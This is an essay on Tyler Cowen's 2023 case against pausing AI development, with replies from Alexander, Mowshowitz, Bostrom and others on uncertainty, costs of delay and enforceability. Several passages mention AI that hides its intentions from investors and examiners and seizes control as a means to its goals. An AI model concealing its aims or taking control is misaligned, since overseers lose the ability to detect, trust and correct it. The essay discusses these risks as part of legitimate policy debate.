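# Tyler Cowen's case against pausing AI development

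## The 2023 pause proposals and Cowen's writings against them

Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University in Virginia. According to his profile in the Athenaeum Review, he holds the Holbert L. Harris chair there and leads the Mercatus Center, a research centre. He writes the economics blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok, and in 2023 he also wrote a column for Bloomberg Opinion.

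At the end of March 2023, two proposals to stop training more powerful AI models appeared at almost the same time, and Cowen spent part of that spring arguing against stopping. One proposal was for a temporary pause in training models above a stated level of capability, and the other was for a halt with no end date. Their supporters feared, among other things, existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. They wanted time for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

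Both proposals targeted training, the stage when a company builds a model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in mid-March. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023), explained why training looked like the place to intervene. A big training run is slow and expensive and needs a lot of controlled equipment, so there are few places to watch, but almost anyone can build on a model once it exists.

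### The FLI letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a think tank that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014. In its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the institute asked all AI labs to immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

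The labs were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols with independent experts, and outside experts would audit the protocols. Any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, but the letter's footnote supports it with a much weaker OECD principle, that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". FLI also listed what it wanted from policymakers, a list Cowen would later single out: new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic content, auditing, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption.

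The proposed pause was narrow. FLI wrote that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general, and added in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) that systems already on the market could stay there. It suggested setting the limit by the amount of computation used in a training run, since most researchers consider computation a good proxy for a model's power. In *AI 6 Agents of Change*, his news roundup the following week, Mowshowitz presumed that at most three companies could train anything above the limit within six months: Google, Microsoft with its partner OpenAI, and Anthropic.

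The letter is less clear about what should happen after the six months. FLI conceded in the FAQ that its governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped the pause would build political will for them. The letter also contains a general rule that labs should develop powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. Mowshowitz was glad of the letter on the whole, but this rule worried him most because he thought such a burden of proof came close to a ban. He also complained that FLI had conflated fears about propaganda and lost jobs with the fear of losing control of civilisation. A reader could therefore take the letter as a modest six-month request to three companies or as the first step of something much longer, and its critics and defenders often had different readings in mind.

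FLI's letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the public first saw it about a week later. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) dates the signature of Bengio, the institute's founder and a leading AI researcher, to 29 March. FLI explained that someone had shared the letter on social media while it was still under embargo. Pranksters then added false names. The genuine signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. FLI had consulted Russell and Bengio on the drafting. An early Business Insider report counted 1,125 signatures. The following week the historian Niall Ferguson put the number above 15,000 in *The aliens have landed, and we created them*, a column carried by BusinessWorld, and the letter's page now shows 31,810. Of the Americans YouGov polled, 69% supported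 a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, though Mowshowitz warned that the question was slanted because it began by telling people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter.

### Yudkowsky's demand for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and had been warning about advanced AI for some twenty years. He did not sign the letter. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that the six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected the signatories, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it".

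Yudkowsky's reason was that he saw a different threat. The letter concerns AI that competes with humans, and he was worried about AI that surpasses them. If anyone built such a system under present conditions, he expected every person on Earth to die, and he called this the obvious outcome. He thought researchers might cross the critical threshold without noticing. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first ideas of artificial intelligence to the models of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman intelligence safe could easily take half that long. Researchers could not proceed by trial and error, because nobody would survive the first serious error. On those premises, a six-month pause would achieve almost nothing. He wrote that he would back one if there were a plan that needed only that much time, but that there was no such plan.

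He asked instead for a moratorium on large training runs that was "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips companies use to train their models, and to cap the computing power allowed for any training run, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. He considered one exemption, for systems that work only on biology, but said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters.

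The enforcement measures in Yudkowsky's proposal drew most of the attention. States would track every GPU sold and agree to keep prohibited work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. Many readers took this as a call for violence, or even for a nuclear first strike. In notes of 30 and 31 March, Yudkowsky answered that all laws and effective treaties ultimately rest on force, that he had only been frank about what the plan could require, and that the nuclear risk he meant was retaliation by the country whose data centre had been hit. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He also wrote that he did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

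### Cowen's texts in order

Cowen's side of the argument is scattered over blog posts, columns and a podcast:

- 27 March: in the essay *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), on Marginal Revolution, he argued for going ahead under what he calls radical uncertainty, a state in which nobody can give the long-run outcomes meaningful probabilities.
- The last days of March: in *The permanent pause?*, on the same blog, he answered the FLI letter directly, mainly by asking what public choice, the branch of economics that studies how politicians and officials behave given their own incentives, would predict about such a scheme.
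- Around the same time: he wrote a short rejoinder to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had attacked the essay, complaining of "a gross misrepresentation of what I wrote".
- 3 April: in the Bloomberg column *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023) he put the case to a general readership, claiming that a slowdown would politicise AI, harm national security and drive talent out of American companies, all for very little gain.
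- Early May: The Free Press reprinted Cowen's March essay as "There Is No Turning Back on AI", for readers who had just heard that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google and was warning about the technology.
- About 10 May: in a second Bloomberg column, *Second-guess AI 'experts'* (2023), he disputed that AI researchers are the people to judge whether AI should go ahead.
- May: he made the case in conversation on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk. The episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) has him asking the worriers for a more convincing argument and finding them too ready to empower the state.

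The May column is easy to mistake for more than one piece because newspapers ran it under different headlines, one of them about "prophets of doom", and the Star Tribune printed a shorter version. The Jewish World Review copy is dated 14 March 2023, which cannot be right, since Cowen says in it that Hinton had left Google the week before.

Cowen's 27 March essay was circulating before the letter was news, although people often read it as his answer to the letter. The economics writer Noah Smith (2023) responded to the essay on 28 March, praising it but disputing its premise that Americans had been living without radical technological change. Cowen mentions neither FLI nor a six-month limit, and the TIME article had not yet appeared. He could in principle have seen the letter under embargo, but nothing in the essay suggests that he did. He addresses the general question "whether we should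 halt or slow down AI advances", and argues with someone who has become convinced that AI is likely to destroy humanity. The essay is therefore far more relevant to a halt than to a short pause, and it is unfair to fault it for ignoring the letter's details.

Mowshowitz objected that Cowen misread the proposal in his Bloomberg column of 3 April, when he asked what would happen to small projects that might be curing cancer. Mowshowitz is right about the letter's wording, because a small medical project does not train a model larger than GPT-4 and could have continued. Cowen's worry about what politicians would do once a pause had begun does not depend on that mistake.

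### What Cowen wrote about Yudkowsky

Cowen named Yudkowsky twice in the March essay, both times as "Eliezer". He first described nearly all reactions to AI as "copes", ways of managing one's own unease, "whether from the optimists, the pessimists, or the extreme pessimists (e.g., Eliezer)". He later wrote that nobody can predict the longer-term results of a radical technology: "Not you, not Eliezer, not Sam Altman, and not your next door neighbor." (Altman heads OpenAI.) He also mocked nine-part arguments built on concepts from LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. In these passages Cowen deliberately did not engage with Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting catastrophe. He wrote that "arguing back" on the pessimists' chosen terms was the wrong response.

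Cowen seems never to have replied directly to the TIME proposal. Neither "The permanent pause?" nor the May column mentions Yudkowsky, though the column refers to some critics as "extreme rationalists". A critic has paraphrased one reaction Cowen had to the article, which concerned Yudkowsky rather than his proposal. Cowen reportedly took Yudkowsky's bluntness as a sign that he was not so intelligent, and concluded that people should rethink what intelligence is and what it is good for.

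Still, Cowen had already raised an objection to such a plan in his March essay. He did not think "any international cooperation options are on the table", and a worldwide halt needs a great deal of cooperation. Yudkowsky was hardly more hopeful about the politics. But Cowen concluded that if governments will not act together, America should keep developing AI and collect the benefits, while Yudkowsky concluded that everyone would probably die.

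### The column on experts

Cowen gave Hinton a fuller answer than he gave Yudkowsky. Hinton was harder to dismiss because his own work had made the new models possible, and he now said that companies should not scale them up further until they knew whether they could control them. Cowen granted Hinton's expertise and good faith but questioned whether that expertise was the relevant kind. He argued that judging whether AI will do more harm than good requires modelling how numerous AI systems will check and balance one another, how they will affect labour markets, and which other dangers they might avert. He thought this called for social science as much as computer science, and that perhaps nobody could do it yet. He compared the case with that of Albert Einstein, who urged Roosevelt to build nuclear weapons in 1939 and by 1954 thought the world would be better off without them. He also noted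 that he had not seen national security specialists, who deal with grave risks for a living, resigning in large numbers to warn about AI.

The argument works against Hinton's remarks on unemployment, a subject on which a computer scientist has no special authority. Cowen wrote that those remarks made him downgrade Hinton's judgment. The argument works much less well against the warning about control, because whether developers can predict and steer their own systems is largely a technical question, on which Hinton's knowledge counts for more than an economist's.

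Cowen acknowledged that his column could settle little. He called the AI debate "still largely about priors", the beliefs people bring to it. His own were that decentralised societies are fairly robust, that the world has survived technological upheavals before, that rivalry between nations is permanent, and that intellectuals too easily convince themselves that doom is coming. He added that intelligence is not the dominant factor in human affairs, so even a very impressive AI would probably lack some of the skills needed to destroy or enslave people. Many of the critics, he wrote, start from the opposite beliefs, and neither side had the kind of models or data that economists use to debate the minimum wage.

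By then supporters of a pause felt they had to answer Cowen in particular. At the end of March Mowshowitz wrote that Cowen "feels like the de facto opposition leader", partly because of his own posts and partly because he was sharing every argument against the letter he could find. Mowshowitz regretted that he shared the weak arguments along with the strong ones. Other opponents of the letter included the economist Robin Hanson, the AI researcher Andrew Ng and the forecaster Matthew Barnett, as well as Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan, who thought it distracted from harms that AI was already causing.

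## Unpredictable futures and the benefits a halt would give up

### The argument of the March essay

Cowen's 27 March essay reads more like a meditation than a proof, but there is an argument in it. Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the Free Press reprint, takes roughly these steps:

1. Most living Americans have spent their lives "outside of history". Their country dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and no truly radical technology came along to upset things.
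2. That period is ending, with or without AI.
3. Nobody can foresee the longer-run results of a radical technology. Nobody foresaw those of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels.
4. Every specific scenario for AI is therefore a distant possibility, and human extinction is one such scenario.
5. Continued stasis is not an available option, so a halt would not preserve it.
6. The remaining question is whether people get something in return for the upheaval. With AI they may get a great deal, and without it quite possibly nothing.

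Conclusion: "we should take the plunge."

The main benefit Cowen names is cheap and plentiful intelligence. He also expects AI to help against other existential risks and to prolong American power. The essay gives few examples, but his May column, as printed in the Star Tribune, mentioned deflecting an asteroid, better remedies for climate change and a cure for cancer.

Cowen expects AI to cause a large absolute amount of bad disruption. He compares it to the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He thinks anyone replaying history would still keep the press. He also supports work on alignment and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

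Cowen says nobody can make long-run forecasts about a radical technology, but he makes one himself when he writes that the good will "considerably outweigh the bad". If agnosticism rules out a high probability of extinction, it would seem to rule out counting on immense benefits too. He could answer that he is relying only on a broad tendency, since big inventions have mostly turned out well. But that would concede that broad forecasts are possible, and pessimists could then make their own.

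Cowen also conflates the argument that uncertainty makes extinction unlikely with the argument that stopping AI development is as uncertain as continuing it. A reader can accept either argument and reject the other, and most of the debate in 2023 was about whether extinction is unlikely.

### Does uncertainty make extinction unlikely?

The best-known reply is Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander wrote that people had long reasoned this way about when powerful AI would arrive, and that AI had then moved faster than most of them expected. He looked for a stronger version of Cowen's case and came up with three possible readings, but he thought none of them worked.

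On one reading, Cowen is appealing to a base rate. Things that wipe out humanity are very rare, so without strong evidence the estimated risk from AI should stay very low. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would conclude that the ship was harmless just because its effects were so uncertain. There is no base rate for such ships or for building minds smarter than our own, though one can always invent one. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which gives a rate of zero. But about a dozen times a more intelligent human species has succeeded a less intelligent one, and the older species is always gone, which gives a rate of 100%. The second figure is rough, since some of those older species probably evolved into their successors, but Alexander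 only needs it to show that the answer depends on the choice of comparison. The record of inventions would also contain no human extinctions however dangerous inventions had been, because nobody would be left to record one.

On another reading, Cowen is counting scenarios, so if humanity dies in one of a hundred possible futures, the chance of dying is 1%. Alexander thought this the closest to what Cowen wrote, because Cowen puts AI risk "on a par with" all the other distant possibilities. In the alien example, the aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion, or buy uranium for the trip home, and listing two hundred such stories would bring the risk down to half a per cent. This method treats all the stories as equally likely and equally specific, which they are not. "They want to study us" covers far more possible futures than a story in which the aliens' religion obliges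 them to hand out gingerbread cookies every 555 years.

The last reading is that a danger should be treated as zero if nobody can prove it. Alexander responds with an example from early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could pass between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, and the virus did turn out to spread that way.

Alexander put his own estimate of extinction from AI at 33% and complained that Cowen gave no number, which leaves it unclear whether "distant possibility" means 33%, 5% or 1%. More recently, Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cited a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Cowen would presumably reply that the researchers cannot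 see the future either, which is fair. But then "distant" is his own estimate, and he cannot present it as the neutral position to take when nobody knows.

Alexander's own rule for ignorance is no better, because its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. He wrote that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%, and used a nonsense question, "are bloxors greeblic?", as his example. But if you apply the rule to the color of a car you have never seen, red, blue and green get 50% each, which adds up to 150%. With AI, extinction gets a half if the options are "extinction" and "no extinction", but a third if they are extinction, survival without power and survival in charge. Alexander had just found this fault in counting a hundred alien scenarios, and he does the same thing with two. Philosophers call the rule the principle of indifference, and this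 is the standard objection to it. His 33% doesn't come from the rule either. He says he has thought about the question a lot, but he doesn't show in that post how he got the number.

His main objection still holds. Ignorance alone does not justify a low probability any more than a high one. If Cowen means radical uncertainty strictly, so that no probability is meaningful, he cannot call the risk "distant" either.

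Cowen's complaint that Alexander misrepresented him is partly justified. Alexander quotes the essay at length, but he omits the passage about the end of stasis, which comes between the line about AI risk being one distant possibility among many and "So we should take the plunge". That passage is Cowen's other argument, and without it the conclusion does look like a non sequitur.

Cowen only hints at a better case for a low probability of doom than any of Alexander's three versions. He writes that destruction is easy to describe, while it is hard to say how a complicated society will hold together, so people who argue about the future for long enough drift towards pessimism. At that point, he says, one's "inner Hayekian" should step in, a reference to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who stressed how little any one person can know about a whole society. An argument also becomes less likely to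 hold with each uncertain step it adds. If it has nine steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 39% chance of holding. At 80% a step, the chance is 13%. These are good reasons to assign a lower probability to an elaborate story of doom, but they don't establish how much lower, and even a 13% chance would be frightening.

Mowshowitz's reply to the essay addresses this version. He denied that his fear rests on a long chain of reasoning. He argued that people will build something faster and more intelligent than themselves that can copy itself, and that somebody will give it an ambitious goal. Taking control is useful for almost any such goal, so he expects the same bad end by many different routes, even if most of the details turn out wrong. Likewise, nobody could have predicted all of human history from the discovery of fire, but a sensible observer might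 have guessed that humans would use it to dominate the other animals. This is a good answer to the step from "unpredictable" to "distant", since a process can be unpredictable in detail and still have a likely direction. But to show that he has the direction right, Mowshowitz needs the technical claims that such systems will pursue their goals relentlessly and that attempts to control them will fail, which Cowen refused to argue about.

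### Cowen's demands for models and trades

By May 2023 Cowen was asking people worried about AI for the kind of evidence economists recognise. During this period he challenged them to supply a formal model. In the column comparing the AI debate with the minimum-wage debate, he also said he was not hearing "a more systematic cost-benefit analysis of AI progress".

Cowen's request for a cost-benefit model is reasonable, since anyone who wants to stop a technology ought to say what would be lost. But it is hard to reconcile with his March essay. Such a model requires probabilities, and radical uncertainty means that nobody has them. If a worrier built one, critics could object that the inputs were invented. Cowen himself had recommended going ahead with AI without offering a model.

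Cowen later asked, in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) on Marginal Revolution, why people who expect an AI catastrophe do not bet on falling markets. Some had told him at a conference in Berkeley that the catastrophe would come as a complete surprise, because a very capable AI would hide its intentions. He replied that if markets will not fall even partly in advance, then nothing that happens before the catastrophe will persuade a single additional investor, and he asked why, in that case, anyone is persuaded now.

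Cowen returned to the subject in *Mistakes in financial economics*, an August 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, and this time recommended a specific trade, buying put options. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share or an index at a fixed price until a set date. If that price is far below today's, the option is cheap and pays only in a crash. Cowen told people worried about AI to spend "5k or 10k a year" on such puts and keep the rest of their savings invested as usual. He was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Chivers had said that betting against the market would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. Cowen replied that most of the bad scenarios include a period of visible catastrophe when the owner of a put can still cash in.

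Others objected that an AI takeover would be over by the time anyone noticed it. Cowen replied in *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) that the person making this objection had already noticed the danger, and that other people and the markets would notice it too as incidents accumulated. He added that if the world did end suddenly, people who had bought puts out of their savings would not have given up any consumption.

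Matthew Yglesias, a political writer, gave a different answer in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026). He reported that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI is mostly bullish. They had told him to buy Nvidia, which paid off, and some recommend call options on index funds, which are bets that the market will rise fast. They believe AI will transform the economy and that the transformed world might kill us, and the first belief matters far more to an investor. In market terms, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias did find it "a little embarrassing" that the worriers' position looks so much like the optimists'.

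Share prices may reveal little about the risk of extinction. Suppose investors choosing between cash and shares in an AI company believe that each share will be worth $200 within a year unless everyone dies first. If everyone dies, both are worthless to them, so that outcome doesn't affect their choice, and they will pay close to $200 a share whether they put the chance of death at 5% or at 20%. A high risk of death should reduce how much people save, because money put away for later is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it. That would push up long-term interest rates. But an expected boom pushes rates up too, since people who expect to be much richer also have less reason to save, so a high rate would not show whether investors expected a boom or feared extinction.

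Cowen's 2024 inference fails for the same reason. Investors can come to believe in the danger and still keep their shares, because AI's growing ability makes it look both more dangerous and more profitable. Something like this seems to have happened. Alexander wrote in October 2026 that AI companies' warnings had grown more dire and now included calls to coordinate on slowing down. Concern had spread widely by then, and investors who bet on Nvidia had still made money.

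Falling prices are no clearer a sign of danger from AI. In a 2026 Free Press column, Cowen discussed Situational Awareness, an AI-oriented hedge fund that had lost $35 billion in two weeks of July, and he did not find the episode especially worrying. An investor with the right put options might have made a lot of money in those weeks, but that profit would not have been evidence about whether AI will kill us.

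Cowen's challenge does apply to people who expect years of worsening and highly visible AI disasters. They should want the put options, and those who have not bought any should explain why. Cowen suspects that deep down they do not believe it will be so bad. He may be right, but the size of the risk does not depend on whether they are sincere.

### No way back to stasis

Cowen begins his other argument with an objection to it, asking whether someone would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He replies that staying put is impossible because the old stasis is ending. Everyone will face radical uncertainty anyway, he argues, so it is sensible to gain some benefit in return.

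American dominance could crumble over Ukraine or Taiwan whatever happens to AI, but on Cowen's own account the technological calm is ending because of AI. He mentions biomedicine as a possible second cause and sets it aside. A worldwide halt that worked would remove the main cause, so the claim that stasis is over depends largely on the belief that no such halt can work. Cowen supports that belief with one sentence about the failures of the World Trade Organization and the UN. It may well be correct, but it is a claim about politics, and his reflections on moving history add little to it. Mowshowitz, like Noah Smith, also doubted that the calm had existed, since in his own lifetime people had gone from rotary telephones to spending most of the day online.

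Two uncertain options can also differ greatly in how bad their worst outcomes are. Humanity has survived the collapse of many empires, but it could not recover from extinction. Mowshowitz accepted that AI was out of the box and that nobody was going to prevent the next model, but this does not settle how soon to go ahead. Comparing AI development to a plane flight, he said he still would not board, and wrote that if everyone has to fly eventually, the thing to do in the meantime is to work on air safety.

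Cowen is right that waiting has its own losses and dangers, which supporters of a halt often leave out. Finding out whether they outweigh the risk of going ahead requires numerical estimates of both.

### What delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought AI risk to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a term for an intellect far beyond the human. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison between building such a system and playing Russian roulette. He compares it instead to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will die before long without it. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom wrote that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since about 170,000 people already die every day.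 Marginal Revolution posted the paper's abstract in February 2026.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which works out at some 1,400 years of life. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, going ahead raises life expectancy when

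(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. Almost any risk short of certain doom passes this test. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40 and the cut-off would drop to one in three, which is almost exactly Alexander's estimate of the risk.

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom adds time. People die at a steady rate while they wait, and safety research steadily lowers the chance that the launch goes wrong. Write P for the present chance of catastrophe, m₀ for the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ for the much lower rate after a successful one. On these assumptions it pays to keep waiting as long as a further year of research reduces P by more than

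m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁.

This is roughly the share of people who die during the year, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have saved them. With Alexander's 33% as the starting risk and the life expectancies above, the best delay is about three years and three months if research halves the remaining risk every year. If research removes a fifth of the risk each year, the best delay is nearly five and a half years. If it removes only a twentieth, waiting gains so little that the best delay is about eight months. Bostrom also finds across his cases that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, and that the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. Never launching is best only when the risk is extreme and research barely reduces it.

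He then varies the assumptions. If people care less about the distant future, centuries of extra life count for less and the best launch date is later. If life after a successful launch is also much better than life now, the best date becomes earlier again.

The formula assumes a constant death rate, a simplification that favours haste because it overstates how many people would die in the first few years of waiting. If people have 40 years left on average, a constant rate means that 2.5% of them die each year. The real figure, at 170,000 deaths a day, is below 0.8% of the world's population. Around 31 million people would still die during a six-month pause, the length FLI asked for, but the pause would cause those deaths only if it delayed superintelligence by the full six months and superintelligence would have saved those people.

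The larger limitation is Bostrom's choice to count only people who are alive today. The model therefore treats extinction as the loss of their remaining years and assigns no loss to the generations who would never be born. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to an online forum, he warned that the best timeline all things considered depends on important factors he had left out. In the comments, he said he would not argue that counting only present people is correct. Counting future people can reverse the result. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can in theory be worth it if they lower existential risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and doubts that he will survive AI to reach 65, was not reassured. He called the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*.

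Bostrom's paper comes close to the cost-benefit analysis that Cowen had asked for in 2023, and it supports his point that delay would mean lives lost. It does not support the claim that extinction is a distant possibility, because the user has to supply the probability of catastrophe. It also does not support going ahead without stopping. For many settings, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before putting it fully to use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." That makes sense if safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. FLI wanted its pause much earlier, at the level of GPT-4, when by this reasoning each month of waiting would have improved safety less. Bostrom also warns that even the later pause could do more harm than good if it were badly implemented.

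## Whether a pause could be enforced, and whether it would end

Cowen's main objection to the FLI letter was bad implementation, which Bostrom treats as a caveat. In "The permanent pause?", a short post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen asked who would run a pause and what would ever make them end it. He wrote almost nothing about how dangerous AI might be. The post is mostly questions, so the reader has to supply some of the argument.

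### The objections in "The permanent pause?"

Cowen quoted FLI's list of requests to policymakers and conceded that few people would oppose most of them, but he complained that the list contained no practical plan. He asked whether regulation works that well even in simpler fields, and how long all this was supposed to take. He also asked how the signatories expected Congress to handle basic foreign policy, permitting reform or the next crisis over the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing.

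Congress did deal with the debt ceiling that June, a few days before the Treasury expected to run out of money, in an act that also loosened some permitting rules. But it faced a visible deadline. Nothing comparable would force Congress to end an AI pause, since losses such as medicines that fail to appear would not create a deadline.

Cowen also asked whether FLI had "even a peripheral awareness" of public choice, and the letter contains no sign of any. He did not spell out what public choice would predict, but its standard reasoning suggests that a six-month pause could last for years without anyone acting maliciously. Officials who let training resume will get the blame if something then goes wrong, but they run little risk by extending the pause, because the people whom a delayed discovery would have saved do not know that it would have saved them. A company that already sells the best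 model allowed also gains from a rule that stops others from building a better one.

He then wondered, sarcastically, whether the result might be a regulator "as good as the CDC". In early 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had sent American laboratories a faulty coronavirus test, which set the country back by weeks. Scott Alexander later suggested how supporters of regulation could answer this sort of complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, his summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI. He wrote that regulators usually prevent bad things, but prevent good things too. American medicines are mostly safe, but few get approved and many people die waiting. Anyone who expects AI to cause only a bit more spam would find that prospect depressing, but a person who fears extinction might accept it. This reply works for drug approval but not for the CDC's test, because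 there the agency failed at what it was supposed to do. An AI regulator that failed in the same way could slow the whole industry and still let a dangerous model through.

Cowen also asked what it means to stop "progress" without also stopping improvements in safety testing. FLI's limit on computation is easy to state but only loosely connected to progress. Mowshowitz pointed out that under the letter's terms the labs could keep collecting data, refining existing models and connecting them to other software. He expected GPT-5 to arrive six months later, with almost six months' worth of improvements. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that labs would exploit the definition, for instance by building models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 and using them more efficiently. Some safety research also depends on progress, as Bostrom assumes in his case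 for a late pause.

Cowen closed by calling the letter evidence that its signatories are "not so very good at predicting the future". This is an odd criticism, because he had argued a few days earlier that nobody is good at it.

### A voluntary pause and the government behind it

Mowshowitz answered that most of this did not apply to the proposal. FLI was asking a handful of labs to stop voluntarily, so there would be no government programme for Congress to mishandle or prolong. He compared Cowen to someone who refuses to call for a ceasefire until everyone has agreed on postwar trade deals. He added that if good institutions take years to build, that is no reason to start later.

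Mowshowitz wrote that the letter "isn't calling for us to pass a law for the pause", which is only partly right, because the letter called for a government moratorium if the labs did not pause voluntarily. Andrew Ng had said immediately that the labs would never agree without government intervention. No lab did agree, which left only the moratorium, and Cowen's questions about Congress apply directly to that. Mowshowitz had no answer to them. He listed the "extreme dystopian nightmares" of government enforcement among the reasonable objections to the letter and admitted he did not know how to avoid them.

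In his Bloomberg column a few days later, Cowen also argued that a voluntary pause would not stay voluntary. He wrote that the mere announcement would attract regulators and Congress, and perhaps investigations. This seems right, because if the leading companies announce that their next product may be too dangerous to build, some senator will want to know why. Cowen feared that politicians would then polarise the issue and that the delay could go on indefinitely. Belrose expected the same, and thought the question of when to lift the pause would turn into a culture war that had little to do with the state of safety research. FLI was also counting on political attention, but disagreed with Cowen and Belrose about what politicians would do.

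Belrose also gave a more specific version of Cowen's talent drain argument, that the researchers who care least about safety would go to work for labs in countries that have not paused, perhaps without leaving home. Few people would change employers over a six-month pause, though, so the drain would become serious only if researchers expected the pause to last.

How long a pause should be expected to last depends on what kind of proof would allow work to resume, a question Cowen also raises in his column. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked FLI much the same question, and why the precautionary principle would not keep applying forever. Mowshowitz thought this a very good question. He was already worried about the letter's burden of proof, which he compared to the demands of American drug and nuclear regulators. He would have required developers to show only that a new system can be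 contained and poses no existential risk, not that its effects on society would be positive. He would let work resume after "a bunch of highly robust checks".

Nobody had such checks in 2023. Mowshowitz wrote in the same post that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. The version it tested was substantially weaker than the one OpenAI released, and OpenAI added plug-ins less than two weeks after the release. He thought that if GPT-4 had been dangerous enough for the test to detect, even training it would have been unsafe. So neither FLI nor Mowshowitz, one of its more careful supporters, could tell Cowen what would end the pause.

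### Precedents for a pause that never ends

Cowen feared that a pause would become permanent, and he cited an old Washington saying that in politics there is "nothing so permanent as the temporary". Matthew Barnett, the forecaster who had opposed the letter in March, gave examples in the 2023 debate. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a complete phase-out. In the United States nobody banned new reactors, but nuclear capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the requirements.

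The German case is a less clear example than it seems, because Germany had legislated a phase-out in 2002 and postponed it only in 2010, so the moratorium returned it to a recent policy. The case suggests that a temporary stop can become permanent when many people already want a permanent one. That may well be true of AI. Barnett expected people who fear for their jobs, or who prefer things as they are, to take over a pause that others had begun for safety.

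Barnett also cited the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which he saw as the forerunner of the 1963 treaty against testing above ground. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, so the moratorium is better evidence that a pause is hard to enforce than that it is hard to end. He also listed pauses that did end. In 1974, biologists stopped some recombinant DNA work, which splices genes from different organisms. In 2014, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous, then started again three years later. Unlike FLI, the biologists had a way to tell when work could resume, because they agreed on safety precautions for different kinds of experiment at a conference at Asilomar in 1975.

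Barnett doubted that AI developers could do the same. Many people fear an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination, and he did not see how a company could prove that its system was not doing so. He thought meeting such a standard might take decades. Waiting also makes resuming harder. Chips keep improving during a pause, so the first big training run afterwards could produce a sudden jump in ability, a problem known as compute overhang. A government that sees the jump coming has a reason to extend the pause, which makes the jump bigger. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

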